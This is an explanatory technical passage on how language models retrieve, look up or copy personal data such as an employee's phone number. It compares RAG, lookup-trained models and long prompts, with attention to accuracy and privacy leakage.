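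Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested RAG on a collection the size of the directory. They invented up to 10,000 drug measurements, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017, and asked for exact values, which no model could have guessed. A small embedding model picked five records, and Claude Sonnet answered from them. Every answer was right at every collection size, but there were only 30 questions at each of the larger sizes, so an error rate of several percent could have gone unnoticed.

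### Similarity search and exact lookup

The invented drug records were easy to tell apart because each had its own codes. In a directory, only the name identifies the right entry, and embeddings are weak on rare names. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that an embedding often captures the kind of thing a question asks for, such as a place, without distinguishing one place from another. All 10,000 directory entries contain a phone number, so capturing that a question asks for one doesn't narrow the search.

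Matching words works better on names. The standard method, BM25, scores a record by how often it contains the words in the question, giving more weight to words that few records contain and correcting for the record's length. "Pettifer" is rare, so it counts for a lot. But BM25 would find nothing for "the choir secretary's mobile" if Doris's entry contained none of those words. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found this trade-off in tests, where BM25 did better than embeddings on questions about particular people and things but much worse on more abstract ones.

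Neither embeddings nor character matching handles every spelling. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of "OKC", which embeddings can match to Oklahoma City although the two share no sequence of letters. For the typo "Montegomery", comparing short runs of characters is safer because most of them also occur in "Montgomery". Many systems therefore merge results from more than one method.

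An exact lookup is stricter and never returns a record with a similar key. Zahn and Chana describe one in four steps. A small language model turns the question into a subject and an attribute, such as "Doris Pettifer" and "phone number". The program computes a key from the pair, then fetches the record stored under it or reports that there isn't one. A larger model then words the answer. The lookup takes the same time for a hundred records as for a million. Its weak point is the first step, because the lookup finds nothing if the small model misspells the name as "Doris Petifer".

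To compare the two kinds of search, Zahn and Chana wrote 40 documents in ten groups of four. The documents in each group were nearly identical but gave different values. Embedding search ranked the right one first only 20 percent of the time, slightly less often than picking one of the four at random. Adding key matching raised this to 100 percent. The test was tiny and designed to defeat embeddings, but *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports a similar gap on documents full of numbers. On questions that asked for one printed number from a named row and column, a system based on embedding search was right 12.5 percent of the time, while one that worked through the document in explicit steps was right 70.8 percent of the time.

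Larger collections make similarity search harder. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Reimers and Gurevych that embedding search loses accuracy faster than word matching as the index grows, especially when the embeddings are short. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a related limit. If a search must be able to return any set of k records out of n, the embeddings need at least

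log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

numbers each. C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, and 2γ is the gap in similarity between the records in the set and all the others. The proof rests on the fact that each set needs its own query embedding. These embeddings must stay a minimum distance apart, and only so many of them fit in a space with a given number of dimensions.

The limit hardly affects a request for one phone number. To retrieve any one record out of 10,000, with γ at 0.1, an embedding needs at least four numbers, and real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. To retrieve any set of 1,000 people out of the 10,000, it needs at least 1,354. An assistant could run into the limit if staff asked it for everyone who met some arbitrary combination of conditions, which a database query handles easily. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that storing several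 embeddings per record can avoid limits of this kind. But embeddings fail on names because they represent similar names in similar ways, not because of this limit.

### RAG on rare people and things

*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much retrieval helps with obscure subjects. It used PopQA, a set of about 14,300 simple factual questions, and searched Wikipedia for the answers. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer, and the share that GPT-3.5 then answered correctly.

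| Search method | Rare subjects: answer found | Rare subjects: GPT-3.5 correct | Well-known subjects: answer found | Well-known subjects: GPT-3.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.7% | – | 50.3% |
| BM25 | 62.6% | 30.5% | 53.8% | 42.6% |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 52.3% | 29.7% | 80.0% | 52.7% |
| RPDR (retrained embeddings) | 74.5% | 41.4% | 81.3% | 52.1% |

Retrieval helped most with facts the model was least able to recall. On well-known subjects, GPT-3.5 was less accurate with BM25 retrieval than without retrieval, presumably because poor passages replaced correct answers it would otherwise have given. This risk is small for phone numbers, because the model can seldom recall them without retrieval.

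Retraining the embeddings also showed that their weakness on rare names comes partly from training. Zhang and colleagues generated tens of thousands of practice questions about obscure subjects and kept those whose wording another model could reconstruct from the embedding, expecting these to be the easiest to learn from. After training on them, Contriever outperformed BM25 on rare subjects. Adding a program that chose between the two methods for each question raised the share of answers found to 79.1 percent. The remaining failures were mostly names with unusual spellings, such as "Ern Noskó", for which Zhang and colleagues recommend word matching.

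The scoring was strict. For example, it marked "novel" wrong when the expected answer was "fiction". GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a current one would probably make better use of the same passages. But it still couldn't copy an answer that the search didn't find, and for about a quarter of the rare subjects, none of RPDR's ten passages contained the answer. A staff directory should be easier than Wikipedia because each person has one short entry in a fixed format.

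### How a lookup gives the wrong number

A phone number copied from the wrong datastore entry can do more harm than an invented one, because it is usually somebody's real number, while an invented number may reach nobody. The copied number also looks more trustworthy, because the system can show the record it came from.

Near matches are one source of such errors. Zhang and colleagues asked where John XIX, an eleventh-century pope, was born. Contriever's top result was a page about John X of Antioch, a living church leader born in Syria, and a model that relied on the page would have answered Latakia instead of Rome. A similarity search always has a nearest record, even when the right one doesn't exist. If an administrator has deleted Doris's entry after she left the firm, the search may return Boris Pettifer's. Rejecting results below some level of similarity helps only a little. *SemanticALLI*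 (2026) describes two requests for revenue reports that had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 but needed different data, because they differed in one short code. Its designers added a word-matching check that can reject a result if a required term is missing. For the directory, the program could require both the surname and first name to match.

Namesakes are harder because the names do match. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models several Wikipedia passages about different people or things with the same name. One question was when U.S. Senator Grundy served. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 merged them into one senator who served in both centuries, and GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates without saying which Grundy it meant. GPT-4 gave every answer with the right full name for about 38 percent of questions, or 58 percent after seeing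 two worked examples. Newer models probably do better, but two people in a directory may have the same full name.

Exact lookup doesn't solve this either. Two employees named Doris Pettifer would have the same key, so the database would have to return both numbers or let one entry overwrite the other. Giving each employee a unique staff number keeps the entries apart, but the colleague who asks for Doris probably doesn't know hers. A more capable model can't tell which Doris is meant from the name alone either. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on pairs of people from the history of the Mongol world. In five of the pairs, two different people had the same name, and every model got all five wrong when given only the names. A department or an address would separate the two Dorises if the entries include one and the question mentions it.

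Sometimes the database has already mixed people up, and an exact lookup would return its errors. Li checked four researchers who appeared to be widely cited but whom language models hardly recognised. OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, had credited three of them with papers by namesakes in fields such as chemistry and medicine.

Stale records cause the same problem within one person's data. If Doris changes her number and the firm adds a new entry without deleting the old one, both match her name perfectly. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) tested a similar situation with sets of invented records that had the same name and wording but different answers. With K such records, word matching ranks the right one first once in K tries. Adding a large embedding model raised the success rate for four records from 25 percent to between 34 and 45 percent, depending on the topic. Those answers were ordinary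 words and phrases, some of which may have fitted the question better than others, whereas an embedding provides no basis for ranking one random phone number above another. Storing a date with each entry would let the program choose the newer one, and overwriting the old entry would leave only the new one. Neither helps if nobody tells the firm about the new number, which is roughly how ChatGPT came to give Novak's old address.

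When a search returns more than one plausible person, the assistant can ask which one the user means. *mimeo* (2026), a program that collects a public figure's writings, checks whether a name is ambiguous before it searches. If it is, the program asks the user to choose, or stops if no user is present. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) bases the assistant's response on the number of possibilities. With two or three, the assistant lists each with a short answer. With four to eight, it lists them without answers, and with more than eight it asks an open question.

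If a user asks for Doris Pettifer's phone number and the datastore holds two people with that name, the assistant should ask "Doris in accounts or Doris in the warehouse?" and fetch a number only after the reply. Listing both numbers would disclose one the user didn't need. The question itself reveals where two people work, so the program has to check what the user may see before it offers any choices.

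## Training a model to look facts up instead of memorizing them

RAG gives a model records to copy from, but it doesn't remove personal data the model has already memorized, which a stranger may still be able to extract. Some researchers have therefore changed the training so that a model learns to request facts from a database, with little pressure to memorize them.

### Marking facts and masking their values

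*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general knowledge from specific facts. Knowing that people have birthplaces and birth dates helps a model with millions of texts, while knowing Napoleon's birth date helps only with texts about Napoleon. The paper aims to keep the general knowledge in the model's weights and the specific facts in a database. Later papers call such a system a limited memory language model.

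They prepare the training text in three steps:

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of documents. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Doris Pettifer, phone number) → 5550147392.
2. A smaller model checks the sample and removes lookups whose entity or relation is very hard to predict from the preceding text.
3. Another small model, the annotator, trains on the cleaned sample and then marks the whole training text. The facts it marks become the database.

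The annotator leaves the original words alone and inserts a lookup before each value. The directory sentence "Doris Pettifer's phone number is 5550147392" becomes:

Doris Pettifer's phone number is {Doris Pettifer | phone number → 5550147392} 5550147392

The braces, bar and arrow stand for special tokens. Ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token, but this method does not score its prediction of the value inside the lookup.

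| Part of the text | Scored? | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Doris Pettifer's phone number is | Yes | Ordinary language |
| Opening brace | Yes | When to look something up |
| Doris Pettifer, bar, phone number, arrow | Yes | How to write the request |
| 5550147392 inside the braces | No | Nothing directly |
| Closing brace | No | Nothing directly |
| 5550147392 after the braces | Yes | To copy the value it has just received |

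The training loss is the sum of −log₂ p over the scored tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. In the original sentence, a model that hasn't memorized the number has a loss of about 33.2 bits on its ten digits, and it can reduce that loss only by memorizing them. In the annotated sentence, the digits are already in the text when the model has to predict them. If it copies each one with 99.9 percent probability, its total loss on the digits is about 0.014 bits, so memorizing the number would barely reduce the loss.

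When the finished model writes an opening brace, an entity and a relation, a program searches the database and inserts the value. The search compares embeddings and accepts the closest entry if its cosine similarity is at least 0.6; otherwise it returns "unknown". As in RAG, a request for Doris Pettifer's number could still match Boris Pettifer's entry. Zhao and colleagues also tried restricting the model to requests that exist in the database, but this lowered the accuracy of its biographies.

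### Results with small models

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The annotator extracted 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities from this text. They trained models with and without lookups on the same text and compared them on two tests. FActScore splits model-written biographies into single claims and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, a model fills in the missing fact in a statement.

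| Model | FActScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| 382 million parameters, with lookups | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 40.3 | 67.3 |

On tests built largely around Wikipedia facts, lookups brought the small model close to Llama 2, which is about 18 times its size. This comparison favours the small model because it trained only on Wikipedia. On five tests of general language understanding, the small model averaged 37.8 percent, against 37.7 for the ordinary model. Both scores are not far above the 30.7 percent expected from random guessing, so these tests could miss some damage to the model's other abilities.

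The comparison with RAG was mixed. On FActScore, which tests biography writing, a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model with lookups scored 23.9, and OpenAI's original GPT-2 of the same size scored 20.1 with four Wikipedia passages in its prompt. On T-REx, which asks for one fact at a time, RAG scored higher, 75.8 to 58.7. The two models had different training data, so the method doesn't fully explain the differences in score. A request for Doris's number is more like T-REx than like writing a biography, but RAG may have done well on T-REx because Wikipedia contains many of the test statements almost word for word.

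A lookup also doesn't guarantee that the next words come from the database. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, one model began a sentence that needed a date but looked up the club he had joined. The database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", but the model wrote "July 30, 2015". For phone numbers, a program could catch such errors by checking that the digits in the answer match those in the record.

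All these models were small and trained on far less text than a commercial chatbot. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 90 billion tokens of web text, though its largest model had only 360 million parameters. The model produces a special token instead of writing out a request, and the program uses the model's hidden state at that token to search for a matching piece of text. The value appears only once in the training text, and training doesn't score the model's prediction of it.

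This model scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 1.3 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same web text. Feldman and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to look things up when it should have. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 percentage points. An assistant that gives out phone numbers should therefore always look them up, because otherwise it will probably invent them.

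### Why the model needn't grow with the directory

Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer, the usual design for language models, needs at most eight layers to query a database of any size. The number of parameters in their design grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on the number of people. The directory has two attributes, phone number and address, so the limit on parameters is the same whether it lists 10,000 people or 10 million.

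Their proof describes a model that turns a question such as "Where does Doris Pettifer live?" into the request "FIND address FOR Doris Pettifer":

1. The first block records the position of each token.
2. The second and third blocks compare the start of the question with a fixed opening for each attribute. "Where does" is the opening for addresses, so they set a flag for "address" at the end of those words.
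3. After the question mark, the fourth block measures the distance back to the flag. It subtracts the length of the closing words, "live?", to get the length of the name.
4. The model writes the fixed start of the request, "FIND address FOR".
5. Later blocks copy the name from the question one token at a time, and the eighth block ends the request when the copy is complete.

The model then copies the returned address into its answer in the same way. It doesn't need to have seen Doris's name before, because it only has to find where the name starts and stops. Storing addresses in the weights would take more parameters for every extra person.

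The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that each opening identifies one attribute, and that names don't exceed some maximum length. It also assumes that the database returns the right value, so it doesn't cover namesakes or misspellings. And it shows only that suitable weights exist, so training might not find them.

Houliston and colleagues therefore trained small models on the invented people described earlier, this time with lookup requests in the training text. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorized the answers anyway, and they needed more parameters as the number of facts grew. Beyond that point, the number of parameters needed stayed nearly constant. To check what the models had learned, the researchers replaced the facts in the database with different ones. Models trained on few facts then did worse than a program that gave the same answer to every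 question, while those trained on more facts could use the new database.

Adding lookups to the training text therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from memorizing. A firm with 200 employees has only 400 phone numbers and addresses, and a small model trained from scratch on that directory might memorize them. The threshold of 1,000 comes from tiny models and four attributes, so it may differ for other models or data. A developer could add invented employees to the training text until the model learns to use the database.

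Existing models quickly learn to look facts up. When Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, the models learned the request format in fewer than 20 training steps, provided there were enough facts. Memorizing the facts took many more steps and made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at an unrelated test of choosing sensible sentence endings. Learning to use lookups left that ability almost unchanged. However, each answer takes more computation, because the model has to write a request first.

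### Adding lookups to an existing model

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) started with an existing database, as a firm with a staff directory usually would. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to query YAGO, a database of 109 million general facts. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from a sample of those facts, with the database queries included in the text. As in Zhao and colleagues' method, training doesn't score the model on the values the database returns.

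Each relation, such as "birthplace", has its own special token, so the model can't request a relation that doesn't exist. Adding a relation requires more training, but adding a person doesn't. Models trained on 100 examples per relation wrote almost no correct requests, but those trained on 500 did much better. This resembles the switch that Houliston and colleagues saw, although the two experiments counted different things.

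On PopQA questions about little-known subjects, the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, improved from 16.4 to 78.6 percent. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.3 percent. A RAG version of the small model, which received all the database's facts about the subject in its prompt, scored 54.5 percent. But Crespin and colleagues had replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles, which removed the problem of people sharing a name. They also gave KARLA short descriptions of the people and things it looked up. Without these, the small model scored 56.0 percent, only slightly better than RAG.

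The researchers write that KARLA also beat RAG on FActScore, but their own figures show RAG slightly ahead at three of the four model sizes. KARLA's clearest advantage was with changed facts. The researchers gave 400 entities in the database the facts of other entities, so that Paris might have London's population. KARLA gave the new value 96.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for RAG. The difference was greatest for famous subjects, where the RAG model sometimes gave the value it had memorized instead of the one in the record. Among the least-known quarter of subjects, KARLA scored 97.3 percent and RAG 89.1 percent. The difference would probably be smaller for Doris too, because few models have memorized an old phone number for her.

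KARLA's behaviour after a failed lookup is unsuitable for phone numbers. During training, Crespin and colleagues made 10 percent of lookups fail so that the model would learn to continue from its weights. This is useful for a biography, where a model trained on enough text can often supply the missing fact. But if Doris's entry is missing, the model may invent a number or reveal one it has memorized. A developer would have to train it to say instead that it has no number.

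KARLA also can't remove personal data that is already in the weights. Qwen3 had finished its initial training before the researchers began masking database values. Masking limits what the model memorizes during fine-tuning, but it doesn't affect a phone number that Qwen3 had already learned from a web page.

### Keeping whole documents out of training

A developer can also split the text by document, training the model on some documents and keeping others only in a datastore. To study this choice, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave the models datastores of various sizes and tested them on nine sets of questions.

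Small datastores provided most of the benefit. Across the models and tests, a datastore with one token per model parameter typically gave 91 percent of the largest improvement measured. Once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter, adding one token to the datastore improved its predictions of the right answers more than training it on several more tokens would have. Smaller models had larger increases in the probability they gave to the right answer, but larger models improved more in multiple-choice accuracy.

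The finding about small datastores isn't a reason to expect them to work for phone numbers. Many web pages can help a model answer a general science question, so a random sample will probably include a useful one. If each phone number appears on only one page, a datastore with a tenth of the pages holds only about a tenth of the numbers. A datastore used as a directory therefore has to be complete, even if the later entries add little to average test scores.

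Singh and colleagues also compared datastores of new text with datastores of text the models had already trained on. For the larger models, text they had already seen gave 72 to 92 percent of the improvement that new text gave. Retrieval is therefore useful even when a document was in the training data, but the document's personal data is then exposed in both the model and the datastore. A firm has little reason to accept this for a staff directory, which teaches a model almost nothing about language. It can leave the directory out of training altogether, and then no annotator has to recognise every number in it.

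### What masking leaves in the weights

Masking is more useful for documents that are worth training on but also contain personal data, such as emails and web pages. It protects only the data the annotator marks, because the model trains on any number the annotator misses as ordinary text.

The method is likely to miss some numbers. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o to insert a lookup only after the text had mentioned both the entity and the relation. In "For tickets, ring 5550147392 and ask for Doris Pettifer", the name comes after the number, so the earlier text doesn't show whose number to request. The cleaning step is designed to remove lookups that a model couldn't predict from the earlier text, as well as some judged too specific. This makes sense for teaching a model to write good requests, but it leaves those values unmasked. The annotator was also trained on encyclopedia text, where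 private phone numbers are rare.

The later work suggests that the first annotator missed many facts. Feldman and colleagues extracted about 240 million entries from a Wikipedia collection roughly the same size as the one from which the first annotator extracted 54.6 million. Their rebuilt version of the earlier method produced about 145 million. The counts may treat repeated facts differently, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, but they show how much the result depends on the annotator.

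Repetition makes misses more likely. If Doris's number appears in 300 emails and the annotator marks 95 percent of the mentions, the model still trains on 15 of them as ordinary text. Masking would cut leakage to about a twentieth if leakage rises in proportion to repetition, as Lukas and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. But misses may not be spread evenly. An annotator that doesn't recognise the layout of Doris's email signature could miss her number all 300 times.

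A number repeated within a single document is less of a problem. If the first mention is still in the text the model is reading, the model can copy it to predict the second, so it gains little from memorizing the number.

Researchers have tried to measure what remains in the weights by switching the lookups off. The table compares ordinary models with lookup models that answered without their databases. The figures from Feldman and colleagues are for their models trained on web text.

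| Test | Ordinary model | Lookup model without its database |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx, Zhao and colleagues | 52.0 | 38.5 |
| T-REx, Feldman and colleagues | 50.5 | 33.3 |
| PopQA, Feldman and colleagues | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA, Feldman and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The lookup models answered fewer questions correctly without their databases, as intended, but they still got many right. Some of these answers were probably guesses. For example, one T-REx statement, "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", should be completed with "actor", which a model could get right without having learned anything about Sahni. The PopQA scores are so close that they give little evidence that masking kept facts out of the weights. On SimpleQA, where guessing is harder, even the ordinary model answered almost none of the questions correctly, so there was little memorization for masking to prevent. Results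 from these small models can't establish how well masking would work in a large model that would otherwise memorize many rare facts.

Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence from profiles of invented authors, whose details no model could have known beforehand. An ordinary model's loss on the facts fell quickly as it trained on the profiles, which suggests that it was memorizing them. With masking, the loss on those facts stayed high. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. GPT-4o had annotated all of the profiles, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts that an annotator misses.

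In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) report the largest test of individual facts. They deleted facts from the database of the 382-million-parameter model, turned retrieval off and asked for the deleted facts in six wordings. The model gave the deleted answer in about 13 of 12,228 trials (0.11 percent). With retrieval on, it gave deleted answers more often, drawing on similar entries that remained in the database.

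The 0.11 percent figure probably understates how much an attacker could extract. The software made the model more likely to attempt a lookup, and with retrieval off the lookup apparently returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to give an answer it had stored. Someone with a copy of the weights could instead block the lookup tokens, as Feldman and colleagues did, and make the model continue in plain text. The audit also didn't compare the model with an ordinary one of the same size. A model this small might have recalled few of these facts even without masking.

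None of these studies tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses or home addresses from a lookup model. A suitable experiment would plant invented numbers in the training text, repeat some more often than others, and deliberately leave some unmarked. Researchers could then block the lookups and try to extract the numbers from both the lookup model and an ordinary one. These planted strings are called canaries, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses them to study how masked context affects memorization during fine-tuning.

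*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training. A model trained this way can't connect a phone number with Doris's name if the software has replaced every mention of her. But unless the software also replaces phone numbers, the model could still memorize the digits and reproduce them after text it saw in training.

Even a perfect annotator would only move the personal data from the model's weights to the database. If it marked the number on the choir's web page, the number would be stored under Doris's name, where a stranger could find it more easily than in the weights. Singh and colleagues give a similar warning about datastores built from web text. The developer could delete every entry whose relation is "phone number" before releasing the system, but the annotator Zhao and colleagues used produced 8.5 million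 different relations, so some of Doris's details might be under "contact", "telephone" or "for tickets" instead.

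## Putting personal data in the prompt

Once a program has fetched Doris Pettifer's number from a database, or Doris has typed it in herself, the model usually has to copy it from the prompt into its answer. Models are good at this, and one appearance in the prompt is normally enough, whereas a model may need hundreds of exposures to store the same number in its weights. The same ability means a model can disclose the number by copying it into a message to the wrong person.

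### How attention copies a number

Transformers copy text by means of attention, a calculation that lets the model use any earlier token when it predicts the next one. For each token in the prompt, the model computes a key, which determines when that token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. Both are lists of numbers. The model also computes a query for the position it has reached. Multiplying the query by a token's key gives that token a score, and the scores become weights:

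weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The result is an average of all the values, using these weights. If one token scores far above the rest, the result is almost exactly that token's value. A kNN-LM weights its neighbours in much the same way, but its keys come from a datastore instead of being computed from the prompt, as they are in attention.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a transformer with two layers can copy long strings by matching the last few tokens it has written to the same tokens earlier in the text. For the line "Doris Pettifer, 5550147392", the method works like this:

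1. The first layer adds to each token some information about the tokens just before it. The first digit of Doris's number now also represents the fact that "Doris Pettifer," came before it.
2. When the model has written "Doris Pettifer," in its answer, the second layer gives the highest score to the token that followed those words in the prompt.
3. That token is the first digit, 5, so the model outputs a 5.
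4. The latest words are now "Pettifer, 5", which match the prompt one place further along. The model outputs the next digit and continues to the end of the number.

The method can go wrong if the same run of tokens appears twice, because the model then has two places to copy from. Jelassi and colleagues proved that the error rate is lower than the probability of such a repeat. For a text of L random tokens from an alphabet of D, that probability is less than L²/Dⁿ when the model matches the last n tokens. With 1,000 random letters, matching five letters keeps the error rate below 8.4 percent, and matching eight keeps it below 0.0005 percent. The researchers also trained small transformers to copy strings and found that copying failed when the strings contained long repeated runs.

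Short digit sequences often repeat in a directory. Suppose each digit is one token and the model has written the first three digits of Doris's number. Among 10,000 random numbers, those three digits appear in about 70 other places followed by at least one more digit. After six digits, the average number of other matches falls to 0.04. But if Doris's employer gave everyone a number with the same first six digits, those digits would match all 10,000 entries, and the model would have to keep using her name to keep copying from the right entry.

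Copying from the prompt also avoids some of the problems with recall from weights. Berglund and colleagues showed that models trained on "A is B" often fail when asked about B. They noted that the same models can usually make the connection when "A is B" is in the prompt. An assistant with the directory in its prompt could therefore tell a colleague whose number 5550147392 is. This would help someone returning a missed call, but it would also let a stranger who found the number identify its owner.

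Longer prompts make copying harder because every token gets some of the attention weight. Suppose the right digit scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The right digit gets 99.9 percent of the weight with 20 other tokens in the prompt, 84 percent with 4,096, and only about 10 percent with 200,000. To get 99 percent in the longest prompt, it would need a score of about 16.8. Real models have many sets of attention weights in many layers, so a low weight in one of them needn't cause a wrong digit. But the example shows why a model that copies perfectly from a short prompt may make mistakes in a long one.

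### Phone books in the prompt

In 2024, two groups of researchers compared transformers with state-space models, such as Mamba, which take less compute to run on long text. They put artificial phone books in the models' prompts and asked for one person's number. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token it has processed. A state-space model instead keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each token. Its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, but everything needed later has to fit in the state.

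Jelassi and colleagues proved that a state-space model will fail to copy a random text more than half the time if its state is more than one bit smaller than the text. The proof compares the number of possible states with the number of possible texts, much as Houliston and colleagues compared models with directories. The directory's phone numbers contain about 332,000 bits, which would fill a state of about 10,400 32-bit values. The model needs that much space if it reads the directory before the question, but if the question comes first, it needs to keep only Doris's line.

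A state-space model needs a large enough state and must also learn to use it. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best state-space models. In another experiment, they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The state-space models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' declined gradually.

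The phone-book test used existing models without further training. Pythia transformers, which Subramani and colleagues later tested for leaks, did much better than Mamba models of similar size. With 70 or more entries in the book, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion. Mamba was nevertheless better at predicting ordinary text from the Pile, so a model's general quality is a poor guide to whether it can find a phone number in its prompt.

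*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with models of about 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The transformer found nearly every number in phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of text it had trained on, which holds about 200 people at 20 tokens an entry. The state-space models often returned numbers with only some of the digits right. A partly correct number is as useless to a caller as an invented one, and it may be more likely to reach a real person if the area code is correct.

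Those state-space models had enough memory for the directory's phone numbers. The Mamba-2 version had 56 layers, each with a state of 8,192 × 128 values, or about 59 million in total. At 16 bits per value, that could in principle hold the phone numbers more than 2,000 times over. More training didn't solve the problem either, so the likelier explanation is that the models had not learned to keep arbitrary digits exactly until the digits were required for an answer.

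A few attention layers were enough to fix this. Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers and 28 layers that process each token separately. After they extended it to handle 128,000 tokens, it found phone numbers without error in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens, or about 7,500 entries. They also predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

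These models are now old, but the results are a good reason for developers to test lookup directly when they choose a model. A phone book is also one of the easier places to find a number, because every line has the same layout, each name appears once and the question uses the name exactly as printed. In a long email conversation, Doris may give her number in one message, correct it in another and quote a colleague's number in between. A model may then copy all ten digits correctly from the wrong message. The hybrid had perfect results on the phone book but did less well on three tests that required it to answer questions from several documents.

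### The cost of sending the whole directory

A firm could avoid searching by sending all 10,000 entries with every question. The table assumes 20 tokens per entry and an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The memory column shows the memory taken up by keys and values in a transformer with the dimensions that Waleffe and colleagues used.

| Entries in the prompt | Tokens per question | Memory for keys and values | Cost of 1,000 questions |
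|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 MB | $0.02 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1 GB | $2 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 105 GB | $200 |

The figure of 20 tokens per entry assumes the tokenizer splits each phone number into groups of up to three digits. If every digit is a separate token, each entry needs about six more tokens, and the full directory comes to 260,000. The costs exclude the question, the developer's instructions and the answer, which are the same in all three rows.

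The memory figures come from the size of the keys and values. The transformer has 32 layers, and in each layer every token has a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each. Each token therefore needs 262,144 numbers, which take up about half a megabyte at 16 bits each. For the full directory, the keys and values take up six times as much memory as the model's weights, although the phone numbers amount to only 42 kilobytes. Many newer models share keys and values within a layer, which can reduce the memory severalfold.

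The computation needed to read a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A directory of 200,000 tokens requires about 20 billion comparisons, repeated many times across the model. Doubling the number of employees would roughly quadruple the number of comparisons.

Sending the directory 1,000 times uses 200 million tokens, as many as training a model on 1,000 sentences about each employee. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, so sending the directory with every question takes more computation overall after roughly 3,000 questions. A firm with 10,000 employees could ask that many in a day. However, the firm would have to train the model again when numbers changed, and the trained model might still give wrong numbers.

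A provider can reduce the computation by saving the directory's keys and values and reusing them for later questions. They can be reused only up to the first change in the prompt, so the directory has to come before the question. If someone corrects Doris's entry, the program has to recompute everything from that line onwards. Reuse also works best when everyone gets the same directory. If managers may see home addresses and other staff may not, each group needs its own saved version, and if every employee has different permissions, little can be shared.

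If only managers may see home addresses, it is safer to leave them out of other employees' prompts, because the model then has no addresses to copy. The alternative is to put one complete directory in everyone's prompt and tell the model to give addresses only to managers. That instruction is only more text that influences the model's predictions, and if someone finds a request that gets past it, the model can copy a hundred addresses as well as one.

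None of this matters much for a small collection. A family's 30 contacts take about 600 tokens, fewer than many emails do, so a program can reasonably include all of them each time the family's assistant answers a question.

### How assistants remember a user

A chatbot's weights don't change when Doris tells it her phone number, so the model has no memory of it in her next conversation. Assistants therefore use a program that saves short statements, such as "The user's phone number is 5550147392", outside the model and inserts them in later prompts. The program may insert all of them or search for the ones that seem relevant, as in RAG. The model copies the number from a prompt that Doris doesn't see, so the assistant appears to her to have learned it.

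The notes take up little space in a prompt, since a hundred statements of 15 tokens each add 1,500 tokens. They are also easier to correct than weights, if the program replaces old statements instead of just adding new ones.

Notes about one user often contain other people's data. Doris might ask for help with a letter to her sister and include the sister's new address. The sister has not agreed to have her address stored and may not know that it is. Doris may have forgotten that it is stored by the time the assistant next uses it.

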